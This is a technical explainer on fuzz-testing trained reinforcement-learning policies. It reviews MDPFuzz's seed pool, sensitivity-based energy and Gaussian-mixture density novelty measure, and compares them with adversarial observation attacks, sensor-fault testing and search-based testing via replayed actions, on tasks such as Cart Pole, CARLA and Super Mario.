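# Fuzzing reinforcement-learning policies with novelty and density guidance

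## What does it mean to fuzz a trained policy?

Fuzzing is a software testing method in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program many random or randomly altered inputs and records the ones that make it fail. The word dates from 1990. According to *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (Ichikawa, 2025), Miller and colleagues, after noticing that line noise during remote logins crashed programs, fed random characters to 88 UNIX utilities and saw 25 to 33% of them crash or hang.

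In the 2020s researchers applied fuzzing to trained policies. A policy is a model, usually a neural network, that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses an action. It might control a simulated car or a walking robot. The tester varies the policy's starting situation, lets it act, and looks for starts that end in a collision or a fall. Many of these fuzzers also measure how much each new run differs from earlier ones, because unfamiliar behaviour may lead to unknown failures. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) introduced the fuzzer that much of the later work builds on or compares itself against.

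### The decision process

The tasks that such policies perform have a standard mathematical description, the Markov decision process. Cart Pole, a small benchmark, has all of its parts. A pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, the cart slides along a frictionless track, and the policy must keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. The Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page gives the details:

- The state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity.
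- There are two actions, a push to the left and a push to the right.
- The transition function is the physics: it takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
- The reward is +1 for every step taken, the last one included.
- The policy is the rule that picks a push for each state. It is the part under test.

A run starts with all four numbers drawn at random between −0.05 and 0.05. The angle is in radians, so the pole tilts less than 3° at the start. The run ends when the pole leans more than 12°, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. The total reward is the number of steps the run lasts, so a perfect score is 500.

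"Markov" refers to the assumption that earlier states don't help predict the next state once the present one is known. In symbols, Pr(s_{t+1} | s_t, …, s_0) = Pr(s_{t+1} | s_t). This is why Cart Pole's state includes the two velocities. Nobody could tell from position and angle alone whether the pole is falling or swinging back up.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ below 1. Because this expectation is an average, a few starting states from which the policy always fails barely lower it. Fuzzing searches for these states after training, when the policy is fixed. The method does not depend on how the policy was trained, and Pang and colleagues also tested models trained on labelled data or by imitating an expert.

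### From programs to policies

An ordinary coverage-guided fuzzer, such as LLVM's *libFuzzer*, starts from a seed pool, a collection of sample inputs for the program under test. It takes an input from the pool, mutates it by changing, inserting or deleting a few bytes, and executes the program on the result. If the program crashes, the fuzzer writes the input to disk. If the execution reaches code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds the input to the pool and later mutates it in turn. The gain comes from keeping partial successes. LLVM's documentation has a toy program that crashes only on input beginning with "HI!" and checks the three characters one after the other. Blind guessing would hit those three bytes about once in 16.8 million attempts. In the documented session the fuzzer keeps inputs that reach new code along the way, and the last progress line before the crash carries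 the number 1,832. (By default libFuzzer also watches the values that the program compares, which helps in a case like this.)

Code coverage is of little use for fuzzing a policy. A typical neural network performs the same sequence of multiplications for every observation, so the first run already executes nearly all of its code. Policy fuzzers instead measure progress by what happens during a run.

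| Part of the method | Fuzzing a program | Fuzzing a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A string of bytes | A starting state |
| Mutation | Change, insert or delete bytes | Add small random noise to the starting state |
| Execution | One call of the program | One run, up to a step limit |
| Failure | A crash, a hang, a memory error | A bad outcome that the tester has defined |
| Reason to keep an input | It reached new code | The run earned less reward, or looked new |

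The analogy is weak in its last row. A bug in a line of code cannot cause a failure until some input reaches that line, so a fuzzer must cover the line to find the bug. No such rule connects new kinds of runs to failures in a policy. For example, a car may take a route unlike any before and arrive safely. Whether novelty leads to failures in policies is therefore an empirical question, and experiments on it have produced conflicting results.

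The general loop, as Pang and colleagues set it out and as Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, restate it, has six steps:

1. Sample starting states at random, run the policy from each, and store them in the seed pool with their total reward, their energy and a measure of novelty.
2. Pick a stored starting state at random, with a probability proportional to its energy.
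3. Mutate it slightly, and check that the result is still a legitimate starting state.
4. Run the policy from the mutated state for up to *M* steps, and record the sequence of states and the total reward.
5. Apply the oracle, the rule that decides whether the run counts as a failure. If it does, save the starting state in the list of results.
6. If the run was not a failure, decide whether to keep the mutated state. MDPFuzz adds it to the pool if its total reward is lower than that of the state from which it came, or if its density, an estimate of how common such a run is among those already seen, falls below a threshold.

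Steps 2 to 6 repeat until the budget runs out. Pang and colleagues sampled for two hours and then fuzzed for twelve, while Mazouni and Gotlieb gave their own implementation a budget of 5,000 tests. The unguided fuzzer omits the density condition in step 6, so it keeps only inputs that lower the reward. Random testing draws each starting state afresh, with no pool, mutation or feedback.

The fuzzer adds a failing input to the results, not to the pool, so it never mutates that input further. But the state the input came from stays in the pool, and another small mutation of that state may well fail in much the same way.

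Energy changed its meaning on the way from programs to policies. In AFL, an influential fuzzer for ordinary programs, energy sets how many mutations the fuzzer makes of a seed once it has chosen it, as Ichikawa explains; *Smart Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) describes it as the time spent on that seed. In MDPFuzz it sets how often the fuzzer chooses the seed in the first place, and its value is the seed's sensitivity. To measure sensitivity, the fuzzer nudges the starting state by a small random amount Δ, runs the policy from both versions, and computes

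sensitivity = |r − r_Δ| / ‖Δ‖,

where r and r_Δ are the two total rewards and ‖Δ‖ is the size of the nudge. Suppose a nudge of size 0.01 cuts a Cart Pole run from 500 steps to 440, and a nudge of the same size to another stored state cuts it from 500 to 490. The sensitivities are 6,000 and 1,000, and the fuzzer will pick the first state six times as often. The estimate costs at least one extra run for every state in the pool.

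Cart Pole also shows why reward alone may not be enough to guide a fuzzer. A good policy scores the full 500 from almost every start. Among those starts, a small change doesn't affect the reward, so sensitivity is zero, and a mutation lowers the score only if it makes the policy fail. Yet some of these runs may have come close to failing, with the cart far off centre and the pole at 10° before the policy recovered. The best intuitive argument for a novelty signal is that the sequence of states can distinguish these runs from steady ones with the same total reward.

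### What the tester can see and control

Pang and colleagues call their method, MDPFuzz, black-box. The tester sees only the sequence of states in a run and its total reward, not the policy's weights or neuron activations, the reward formula, or the environment's equations. The tester therefore cannot calculate how to change a starting state to make the result worse, and has to find out by running the policy. The label is slightly misleading compared with its use in software testing, where, as Ichikawa defines the terms, a black-box fuzzer detects only crashes, while a grey-box fuzzer also collects lightweight information about each execution and uses it to guide the search. MDPFuzz guides its search with the recorded states, so its loop is closer to the grey-box kind.

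The tester does need to be able to place the environment in a chosen starting state many thousands of times, which in practice requires a simulator. It helps if the simulator is deterministic, as LLVM also recommends for ordinary programs under test. Otherwise the policy can fail from a starting state once and succeed from it the next time, and a drop in reward may be due to chance. Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the random seed in two of their environments, Bipedal Walker (a two-legged robot on rough ground) and Lunar Lander (a spacecraft that must touch down safely). They found no way to do so fully in CARLA, a driving simulator where other vehicles take random directions at intersections.

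### Failure, oracle and solvable input

A policy only outputs actions, so it gives no obvious sign of failure like a program's crash, and the tester has to define which outcomes are bad. This definition is called the oracle. In Cart Pole, a run fails if the pole or the cart goes beyond its limit. Pang and colleagues counted a Bipedal Walker run as a failure if the robot's head touched the ground, and a CARLA run as a failure if the car hit a vehicle or a building. The choice of oracle affects how many failures are counted. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) also counted a CARLA run as a failure if the car did not reach its destination within 200 steps, so a car that stood still would fail their oracle but pass Pang and colleagues'.

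Earlier tests of neural networks often used a different oracle, inconsistency, which counts it as a defect if a harmless change to an image changes the network's answer. Pang and colleagues checked whether this oracle suits driving. They ran a policy in CARLA from 1,000 random starts for 100 frames each and forced the steering hard left or hard right in some randomly chosen frames. No runs ended in a collision when 1% of the frames were forced, but 2.3% did when 10% were forced, and 11.5% did when 50% were forced. A policy that acts repeatedly can correct its own mistakes, so a single odd decision is weak evidence of a defect. The papers on policy fuzzing therefore use the outcome of the run.

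Some bad outcomes are unavoidable under any policy. If Cart Pole started with the pole at 11.9° and falling fast, no push could prevent a failure. Pang and colleagues therefore count a failure as a bug only if the starting state is solvable, meaning that an optimal policy starting there would never enter a failure state. This definition is clear but hard to apply, because nobody has the optimal policy for a task like driving in city traffic. Testers instead use substitutes, such as limiting the mutations or having a second policy attempt the same start.

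### Rare failures and how to count them

The obvious alternative to fuzzing is to run the policy from random starting states and count the failures. This gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate but reveals little about the failures themselves. Mazouni and Gotlieb tested a Lunar Lander policy on four million evenly spaced starting states and found that it failed on about 0.5% of them. At that rate, 200 random runs would produce one failure on average, with a 37% chance of producing none. A tester would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Failures were also much more common in some regions of the input space than in others, so a policy with a low average failure rate can still be unreliable under particular conditions.

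For a fast simulator, 600 runs is a small number. In twelve hours, Kang and colleagues ran about 627,000 random tests of a policy for MountainCar, a simple task in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley. In CARLA, they could run only about 2,400 in the same time. A failure that occurs from one start in 10,000 would turn up dozens of times in the MountainCar tests, but would have only about a one-in-five chance of appearing at all in the CARLA tests. The case for guided search is therefore strongest when runs are slow and failures are rare.

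A fuzzer can be judged by its throughput, the number of tests it runs in a fixed time, or by its yield, the share of those tests that end in failure. The number of failures it finds is the product of the two. Guiding the search can raise yield, but it lowers throughput because the calculations take time away from running the policy. In Kang and colleagues' Bipedal Walker results, QDFuzz, a fuzzer designed to find varied failures, had a yield of 5.56%, compared with 1.81% for random testing. But it ran about 132,000 tests in twelve hours, compared with about 445,000 for random testing, and found fewer failures (7,330 against 8,026).

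The form of the budget matters for the same reason. If the budget is a number of hours, as in Pang and colleagues' experiments, the result depends on both throughput and yield, and it changes with the hardware. With a fixed number of tests, as in Mazouni and Gotlieb's replication, fuzzers are compared only on yield, so a fuzzer's slowness is hidden unless the tester also reports running times.

Neither quantity measures variety, the number of different ways in which the policy fails. Kang and colleagues treat two failures as distinct if they differ in the starting state or in the course of the run, so a car that hits the same obstacle from two slightly different positions counts twice. They argue that the causes may differ, with a misjudgment in one case and a slow reaction in the other. But this rule also means that a fuzzer can find many "distinct" failures that are small variations on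 one weakness. To measure variety separately, they group similar failures, once by starting state and once by the course of the run, and count the groups. Ten failures from different groups may be more useful to an engineer repairing the policy than a thousand from the same group.

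## Should a fuzzer change the starting state, the observations or a later state?

In Cart Pole, for example, a tester could start the pole at a slightly different angle, report a false angle to the policy without moving the pole, or move the pole to a new angle at step 200. The policy may drop the pole in all three cases, but the failure means something different in each.

| The tester changes | A failure shows that | The main doubt |
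|---|---|---|
| The starting state | The policy fails in this situation despite correct information | The start may be unrealistic or unsolvable |
| The observations | The policy fails when its sensors err in this way | Real sensors may never err like this, or no policy could cope |
| A later state, set directly | The policy cannot recover from this state | Perhaps no run could reach it |
| A later state, reached by replaying actions | The policy cannot recover from a state that can really occur | The policy may never take the actions that lead there |

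Most policy fuzzers change the starting state, including recent ones such as *DreamTest* (2026) and the tool that He, Shi and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning from the Test*. The starting state can include more than the position of the car or robot. For CARLA, Kang and colleagues used inputs of 66 numbers that also set the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles. Rain lasts for the whole run, so a change at the start can affect every later step.

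### MDPFuzz's argument for starting states

Pang and colleagues acknowledged that changing the driving scene partway through a run might reveal more defects, but rejected the idea because it breaks the coherence of the run. For example, another car might appear on an empty road between one frame and the next. If the policy then crashes the car, that crash might be impossible on a real road. MDPFuzz therefore rearranges the scene once, at step 0, and the simulator produces everything that follows.

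The argument against setting a later state directly has two parts. The state may be unreachable, and a policy that remembers recent frames would receive a history that could not have happened. The second objection does not apply if the policy uses only the present state. By the Markov property, continuing from a later state is then the same as starting there, so the state only has to be reachable.

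Neither objection rules out false observations. Real cameras freeze and sensors drop out, so an abrupt break in what the policy observes can be realistic.

In the forced-steering experiment, only 11.5% of runs ended in a collision even with half of the frames forced, but this does not necessarily show that disturbances during a run are harmless. Pang and colleagues contrasted this result with the 164 collisions that MDPFuzz found by changing only starting states.

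This contrast is weak evidence for preferring starting states, because MDPFuzz had twelve hours of guided search while the steering changes were random. Even so, 115 of 1,000 runs (11.5%) ended in collisions. Each run lasted ten seconds at ten frames per second, so forcing 1% of frames meant a tenth of a second of bad steering. With more forced frames, random left and right turns would partly cancel out. Ten consecutive turns towards an oncoming car would be far more dangerous than ten scattered ones.

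The experiment also changed the policy's actions but not its observations. The policy received accurate observations of the road in every frame, so it could correct the error as soon as it regained control. A policy that receives false observations may keep making the same mistake for as long as they stay false.

### What false observations do to a policy

The usual formal description comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. They call it the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds an adversary ν, a function that replaces the true state with a false one before the policy receives it:

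a_t ~ π(· | ν(s_t)),  s_{t+1} ~ p(· | s_t, a_t).

Here π is the policy and p gives the probabilities of the next state. The policy chooses an action based on ν(s_t), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s_t. In their example, a car's GPS reading is slightly wrong, so the car follows a route that would be safe from the reported position and hits a wall.

An adversary that could report any observation would make the problem trivial, so the definition limits it to a set B(s) of allowed observations for each true state s. In the experiments, the adversary could change each number in the observation by at most ε.

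For a fixed policy, the value V(s) under the worst possible adversary satisfies

V(s) = min_{ŝ ∈ B(s)} Σ_a π(a | ŝ) Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)],

where R is the reward and γ the discount factor. In each state, the adversary picks the false observation ŝ that leads to the lowest expected future reward, taking into account that it will choose again at the next step. A tester who doesn't know p cannot solve this equation directly.

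Zhang and colleagues approximated the worst case with several attacks. One picks the false observation that changes the policy's action the most. Another learns how much reward each action is likely to bring, then looks for an observation that makes the policy choose a bad action. They compared these attacks with random changes under the same limit ε. The tasks were simulated robots with one leg (Hopper), two legs (Walker2d) and a human-like body (Humanoid). The table gives the average total reward over 50 runs of an ordinarily trained policy.

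| Task | ε | True observations | Random changes | Most harmful attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 734 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 914 |
| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 884 |

Random changes had little effect, and in Humanoid the average reward was slightly higher with them. Deliberately chosen changes within the same limit cut the reward by 77 to 83%. In the video game Pong, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range lowered the score from a perfect 21 to −21, the lowest possible. A policy's tolerance of random changes is therefore a poor guide to its tolerance of chosen ones, which is the main reason to interpret the steering experiment cautiously.

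These attacks aren't fuzzing, because they use the policy's internal gradients, which a black-box tester doesn't have, and can alter every observation in the run. Kang and colleagues therefore put such methods in a separate category, adversarial testing. The results show how badly a policy can do when someone deliberately chooses the errors, but not how often an ordinary sensor fault would cause a crash.

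False observations also make it harder to define a solvable input, because the policy that is optimal in the original task may be the wrong standard. Zhang and colleagues built a three-state task in which a particular adversary reduces the optimal policy's reward to zero, while a random policy still earns some. They also proved that in some tasks no policy is best in every state under its worst adversary. The tester should therefore ask whether any policy could have coped with the same false observations. If two situations require opposite actions but produce identical observations, a policy that relies on the current observation alone cannot get both right.

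Fuzzing observations can also make the search much larger. A starting-state fuzzer chooses one set of numbers per run, whereas an observation fuzzer may choose a new set at every step. Pang and colleagues describe CARLA runs of 100 states with 17 numbers each, so an unrestricted observation fuzzer would have to choose 1,700 numbers per run. Restricting the search to recognisable faults would make it much smaller. *Failing Gracefully* (2026), which describes a framework for injecting faults into robots, lists measurement noise, a bias that grows over time, intermittent loss of signal, wrong scaling, and ranges in which the sensor stops responding. A fuzzer could describe many of these faults with a type, a size and a start time. An engineer could also judge whether such a fault is plausible, which is hard to do for 1,700 separate errors.

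### Sensor-fault tests in 2026

Among recent work on trained policies, *EAST*, a testing framework for robot arms by Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), seems to be the closest to an observation fuzzer. It introduces eight kinds of fault. One hides the target object from the camera, and others alter the written instruction, move an object, change its friction, override the gripper or delay an arm. The framework therefore covers false observations, changed starting states and disturbed actions. It records which fault it used and checks after each run that the fault took effect.

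Tian and colleagues tested two policies on six simulated tasks, with 74 applicable combinations of task, policy and fault. *EAST* included all 74 in each of five repetitions and obtained valid evidence for 63. In 82 valid runs, the robot broke a safety rule while completing its task, so an oracle that checked only task success would have missed these violations.

But *EAST* fixes its whole list of tests before the first run, so it has no counterpart to a fuzzer's seed pool or novelty signal. It exposed policies to safety challenges about as often as random sampling of permitted faults did, though its coverage was broader and its records were better. The experiment does not show whether feedback from earlier tests would find more failures.

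Some fuzzers for robot software search over sensor values. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, describes one that injects false but plausible readings, such as wrong distances, tailored to the robot's current situation. According to the survey, it has exposed weaknesses in control logic. An observation fuzzer for trained policies therefore looks feasible, though this doesn't show how well one would work.

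*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports results that allow a rough comparison between false observations and changed starting states. SmolVLA, a model that controls a robot arm from images and written instructions, had a success rate of 79% on the original tasks. The rate fell to 34% with camera changes and 37% with sensor noise, compared with 39% when the robot started in a different position and 64% when the objects had a different layout. There is no common scale for a moved camera and a moved arm, so the ranking could change with the size of the disturbances. Still, a tester who varied only starting states would have missed some severe weaknesses of this policy.

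Tests on physical robots are usually too slow for a search. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) tested two policies for placing a block in a bowl, each with ten trials using working cameras and ten under each of four camera faults. That made 100 trials, each of which could last more than two minutes. A policy that passed all ten trials in one condition could still have a true failure rate as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. Such trials are better for confirming a fault found in simulation than for finding rare faults.

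### Reaching later states by replaying actions

*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues, 2022) tests later states without setting them directly. The tester replays a recorded sequence of actions from the normal start, then hands control to the policy under test. The environment produces every state on the way, so the run stays coherent and the state where the policy takes over is certainly reachable. The tester only needs to be able to act in the environment and see whether a run succeeds or violates safety.

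Their method looks for states in which a mistake would be fatal. An unsafe state is a violation, such as losing a life in Super Mario Bros. A bad state is one from which every policy reaches an unsafe state with probability 1, for example when Mario is already falling into a pit. A boundary state is not bad, but at least one action there can lead to a bad state, as when Mario is at the edge of the pit and still has time to jump.

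A depth-first search finds such states in the following way:

1. From the start, try an action, then another from the resulting state, and so on.
2. On reaching an unsafe state, go back one state and try a different action. If every action from a state has failed, go back further.
3. On reaching the goal, stop. The path that remains is the reference trace, a sequence of actions that solves the task.
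4. Mark as boundary states those states on the trace where an alternative action led to a dead end.

In a random environment, an action can have several outcomes, so the search repeats it. If the rarest outcome has probability p, the search needs log(1 − c) / log(1 − p) attempts to observe it at least once with confidence c. With p = 0.1 and c = 0.9, this rounds up to 22.

The simplest test suite has one test for each boundary state. The tester replays the reference trace up to that state and lets the policy act for a fixed number of steps. The policy fails the test if it reaches an unsafe state within those steps. In a second suite, the tester hands control to the policy a few steps earlier or later on the trace. In a third, the tester goes back *k* steps from the boundary state and tries every possible sequence of *k* actions before handing over control. With two available actions and *k*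 = 3, this suite has eight tests per boundary state.

The reference trace also helps show that the boundary states are solvable. It passed through each one and then reached the goal, so at least one course of action from there avoids failure, though it may not work every time in a random environment. The suite that tries every action sequence loses this assurance, because arbitrary actions can take the policy off the trace and into a bad state.

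*Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* tested Super Mario Bros. policies with different sets of moves, each trained for 80,000 attempts. The tester repeated every test ten times and let the policy act for 40 steps. Every test suite found safety violations in every policy. In the simplest suite, the policy with the most moves failed in about 38% of cases, while one that could only run fast and jump to the right failed in 10%. Starting slightly before or after the boundary states revealed violations that the simplest suite had missed.

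The tests start at points selected for their danger, which a policy might never reach on its own, so these percentages are not failure rates in normal play. A failure shows that the policy recovers badly from a dangerous position, not that it would get into one. The comparison between policies is also weakened because the search built its reference traces using only the two moves of the policy that came out safest, so that policy may have faced more familiar situations than the others did.

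In the same experiments, the correlation between failure frequency and average reward was −0.7 across policies, stages of training and test suites, so higher reward usually went with fewer failures. Among policies with little training, however, the safest one earned the least reward. A fuzzer guided by falling reward will generally move towards failures, but it can also move in the wrong direction.

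The method depends on finding a reference trace, which may be hard in a task like city driving. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) objects that one trace may not pass near every kind of failure. It also claims that the method only works on policies that choose actions at random. That seems mistaken, since replaying actions and then handing control to the policy works equally well if the policy is deterministic.

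Tappler and colleagues used fuzzing to vary the replayed actions. Starting from the reference trace, a genetic algorithm produced 50 generations of 50 action sequences each. It inserted, removed, changed or appended actions, and sometimes joined parts of two sequences. It favoured sequences that earned high rewards and visited many new states, giving new states the most weight. The search did not use the policy under test. Afterwards, the tester replayed the first part of a sequence, let the policy take over, and compared its total reward with that of the full sequence. When the policy took over early, only the well-trained policy with two moves earned more than the sequences.

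Novelty here is the number of states that no earlier generation had visited. This count is informative when runs can return to exactly the same state. With continuous measurements such as speed and angle, almost every state would be new, so the count would hardly distinguish one run from another.

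## How does MDPFuzz measure whether a run is new?

MDPFuzz estimates a run's density rather than counting visited states. It fits a statistical model to the states of earlier runs and calculates how common the latest run would be under that model. If this density is below a threshold τ, the run counts as new, and the fuzzer can keep the starting state that led to it.

A density is probability per unit of volume, so unlike a probability, it can be far greater than 1. For example, Cart Pole draws its starting states evenly from a four-dimensional box with sides of 0.1. The box has a volume of 0.0001, so the density inside it is 10,000. The fuzzer multiplies a hundred such densities together, so the product can be extremely large.

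### What gets into the seed pool

Pang and colleagues make the probability of picking a stored state proportional to its sensitivity. If three stored states have sensitivities of 6,000, 1,000 and 0, their probabilities are 86%, 14% and 0%.

The mutation depends on the task. In CARLA, the fuzzer shifts the positions and angles of all 100 vehicles, drawing the position shifts from a normal distribution. In Bipedal Walker, it adds small random integers to the codes for the types of ground ahead, such as flat, stairs or stump. It keeps the first 20 frames flat and puts a flat stretch between any two hurdles so that a good policy can always get through. Pang and colleagues also tested ACAS Xu, a system that steers aircraft away from each other, and Coop Navi, a game in which three agents must reach landmarks without colliding. The fuzzer moves the agents in Coop Navi and the aircraft in ACAS Xu,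 where it also changes the aircraft's speeds and caps them at 1,100 feet per second.

The reward condition for entering the pool compares a mutated start only with its parent. A driving start that scores 390 without a collision enters the pool if its parent scored 400, even if the pool is full of starts that score 100. Its offspring must score below 390 to enter under the same condition, so rewards tend to fall along each line of descent. The density condition admits starts that the reward condition would reject, including some that score higher than their parents.

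The pseudo-code does not apply the oracle to the nudged runs used to measure sensitivity, so the fuzzer does not record failures in those runs.

Density has no influence on which stored state the fuzzer picks next, which weakens the novelty signal where it should be most useful. Suppose a Cart Pole run scores the full 500 but comes close to dropping the pole, and the fuzzer keeps its starting state because the run looks new. If a run from a slightly nudged version of that state also scores 500, the sensitivity is zero and the fuzzer will never mutate the state. A start close to a failure is more likely than others to have a nudge that changes the reward, but MDPFuzz tries only one nudge per state and may miss it.

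### Deriving the density of a run

Let a run consist of the states s_0, s_1, …, s_{M−1}. By the ordinary rules of probability, its density is the density of the first state times the density of each later state given all the states before it:

p(run) = p(s_0) × p(s_1 | s_0) × p(s_2 | s_1, s_0) × …

By the Markov property, only the latest state matters in each condition, so p(s_2 | s_1, s_0) becomes p(s_2 | s_1), and so on. The density of s_{t+1} given s_t is the density of the pair divided by the density of s_t. Substituting this for every step gives the formula that Pang and colleagues use:

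p(run) = p(s_0) × ∏_{t=0}^{M−2} p(s_t, s_{t+1}) / p(s_t).

Each ratio compares how common a step is with how common its starting state is. If p(s_t) is 0.4 and p(s_t, s_{t+1}) is 0.2, the step contributes a factor of 0.5.

A CARLA run of 100 states with 17 numbers each is a point in a 1,700-dimensional space, and a few thousand runs are too few to estimate a density there. The formula avoids this problem by using only densities over single states (17 dimensions) and pairs of states (34 dimensions).

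The derivation assumes that the recorded state contains everything that affects the next state. In CARLA it can't, because 17 numbers are too few to give even the positions of 100 vehicles, so the formula is an approximation there.

In a deterministic task, where neither the simulator nor the policy involves chance, the starting state determines the whole run, so a run is exactly as common as its starting state. The ratios should then add no information about how rare the run is. They still change the result because the fitted model is only approximate and gives low ratios to steps unlike those it was fitted to. These low ratios may well be a useful signal of unfamiliar behaviour, but they depend on the model's errors as much as on the policy's behaviour.

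### Why there are two Gaussian mixtures

MDPFuzz estimates both densities with Gaussian mixture models. A Gaussian is the familiar bell curve, extended to several dimensions. One Gaussian can describe only a single cloud of points, whereas a mixture adds up several, each with its own position, shape and weight:

p(x) = Σ_k φ_k N(x | μ_k, Σ_k).

Here μ_k is the centre of Gaussian *k*, and Σ_k is its covariance matrix, which sets its width and orientation. φ_k is its share of the total, and the shares add up to 1. Pang and colleagues use ten Gaussians. In a driving task, one might cover cars waiting at a junction and another might cover cars moving along a straight road, although nobody assigns these meanings.

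One mixture estimates the density of single states, which gives p(s_0) and p(s_t). The other estimates the joint density of two consecutive states, p(s_t, s_{t+1}), from the two states joined into one list. The formula uses both kinds of density, and fitting a separate mixture for each is the simplest way to get them.

The mixture for pairs would have been enough on its own. Dropping the second state of each pair gives a mixture for single states, with the same weights and the parts of each centre and covariance matrix that describe the first state. Using that mixture for the single-state density would make the ratio a true conditional density. Two mixtures fitted separately can give different densities for the same state, which introduces an error into the ratio that the fuzzer multiplies in at every step.

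Pang and colleagues considered a method from ordinary software fuzzing, an online form of principal component analysis, which compresses each input to a few numbers and measures distances between the compressed inputs. They rejected it because it assumes that the data form one Gaussian cloud and requires every run to have the same length. Their own formula works for runs of any length, so a tester could lengthen the runs partway through a campaign to put more stress on a robust policy. However, the threshold τ stays at 0.01 whatever the length, while doubling a run's length roughly squares its density. A density of 0.1, well above the threshold, would fall to about 0.01.

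### Updating the mixtures without refitting

The standard way to fit a mixture is the expectation-maximisation algorithm of Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977). For a Gaussian mixture, it alternates between calculating how much of each data point belongs to each Gaussian and moving and reshaping each Gaussian to fit its share of the data. Each round goes through all the data, so a fuzzer that used the algorithm directly would have to go through every stored run again whenever it found a new one.

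MDPFuzz uses an incremental version, DynEM. It relies on sufficient statistics, a few totals that contain everything in the data that matters for the fit. For a single Gaussian, the average of the points and the average of their products are enough to recover the centre and the covariance matrix, and the points themselves can go. DynEM keeps three running averages, G₀, G₁ and G₂, for each Gaussian and updates them for every state *x* of a new run:

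1. Calculate the weight w_k = φ_k N(x | μ_k, Σ_k), which is large if *x* lies near the centre of Gaussian *k*.
2. Replace G₀ with γw_k + (1 − γ)G₀.
3. Replace G₁ with γw_k x + (1 − γ)G₁.
4. Replace G₂ with γw_k xxᵀ + (1 − γ)G₂.
5. Recover the mixture. The share φ_k is proportional to G₀, the centre is G₁/G₀, and the covariance matrix is G₂/G₀ minus the product of the centre with itself.

The mixture for pairs goes through the same steps. The constant γ is 0.01, so each new state makes up 1% of the averages. The amount of computation does not grow with the number of earlier runs.

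Pang and colleagues illustrate the effect with a run of density 0.008. This is below the threshold of 0.01, so the fuzzer adds the starting state to the pool and updates the mixtures with the run, which raises the run's density to 0.048. Similar runs will now have about the same density, and the fuzzer will reject their starting states unless they lower the reward. The fuzzer should therefore stop collecting one kind of run after the first example and move on to others.

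In ordinary expectation-maximisation, each point's weights add up to 1 across the Gaussians, but MDPFuzz's printed pseudo-code has no step that ensures this. If the pseudo-code is followed literally, a state far from all ten Gaussians gets a weight close to zero for each. The running averages then all shrink by 1%, so their ratios hardly change and the Gaussians barely move. The most unfamiliar states would therefore affect the mixtures least. This may be only an omission in the pseudo-code, since dividing each weight by the sum of the weights would correct it.

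MDPFuzz compares a run mainly with the last few new runs, because older runs lose their influence quickly. The constant of 1% applies to each state, not to each run, so after one new run of 100 states, everything earlier retains 0.99^100, or about 37%, of its former weight. After two such runs, it retains 13%. If two more new runs passed through entirely different states, the factor p(s_0) alone would lower the density of the run in the example from 0.048 to about 0.006, and the same run would count as new again.

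A larger γ makes this much worse. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried 20 combinations of γ and the number of Gaussians and found none that was clearly best. Most of their values of γ were 0.05 or higher. At 0.05, a single run of 100 states reduces the weight of all earlier states to 0.6%, so these trials could hardly show how well a mixture that retains more of the earlier runs would guide the search.

### What the measure costs

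Pang and colleagues found the density calculation faster than storing all earlier runs and calculating the new run's distance from each. For CARLA runs of 100 states, the density calculation took 0.25 seconds regardless of the number of stored runs. The distance calculation took 5.3 seconds with 100 stored runs, 54 seconds with 1,000 and 157 seconds with 3,000.

The times for the distance method seem high. Subtracting 1,000 stored runs of 1,700 numbers from a new one takes 1.7 million subtractions, which ordinary numerical software can do in a few milliseconds. The timed version probably used a slow loop or a more elaborate distance, so the speed advantage of about 200 to 1 at 1,000 runs reflects that program as much as the two methods. Still, the time needed to compare runs one by one grows in proportion to their number.

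Whether a quarter of a second matters depends on the simulator. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a network's prediction error as a measure that takes less computation. It also reports how long MDPFuzz's analysis takes, counting everything except running the policy. The table lists these times beside the number of mutated inputs that Pang and colleagues tested in twelve hours. The comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different hardware.

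| Task | Steps per run | Mutated inputs in 12 hours | Seconds per input | Seconds of analysis per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 100 | 3,477 | 12.4 | 0.86 |
| CARLA, imitation learning | 200 | 3,167 | 13.6 | 0.99 |
| Bipedal Walker | 300 | 6,602 | 6.5 | 0.97 |
| ACAS Xu | 100 | 161,543 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Coop Navi | 100 | 531,200 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The analysis takes about 7% of the total time in CARLA and most of it in ACAS Xu. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that the published code used only one Gaussian for Coop Navi, compared with five for ACAS Xu and ten for the other tasks, which may explain the low figure for Coop Navi. In their own implementation, which always used ten, the density calculation took longer than running the policy in every task except CARLA. Pang and colleagues' description of the overhead as small therefore holds only for slow simulators.

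### Why the threshold hardly matters

Over a run of 100 steps, the product of the ratios varies far more than the example with 0.008 and 0.048 suggests, so the threshold does not separate slightly unusual runs from slightly more common ones on a smooth scale. The product is about 8 × 10⁻³¹ if every ratio is 0.5 and about 4 × 10¹⁷ if every ratio is 1.5. Both ratios are unremarkable for a single step, yet the products differ by a factor of more than 10⁴⁷.

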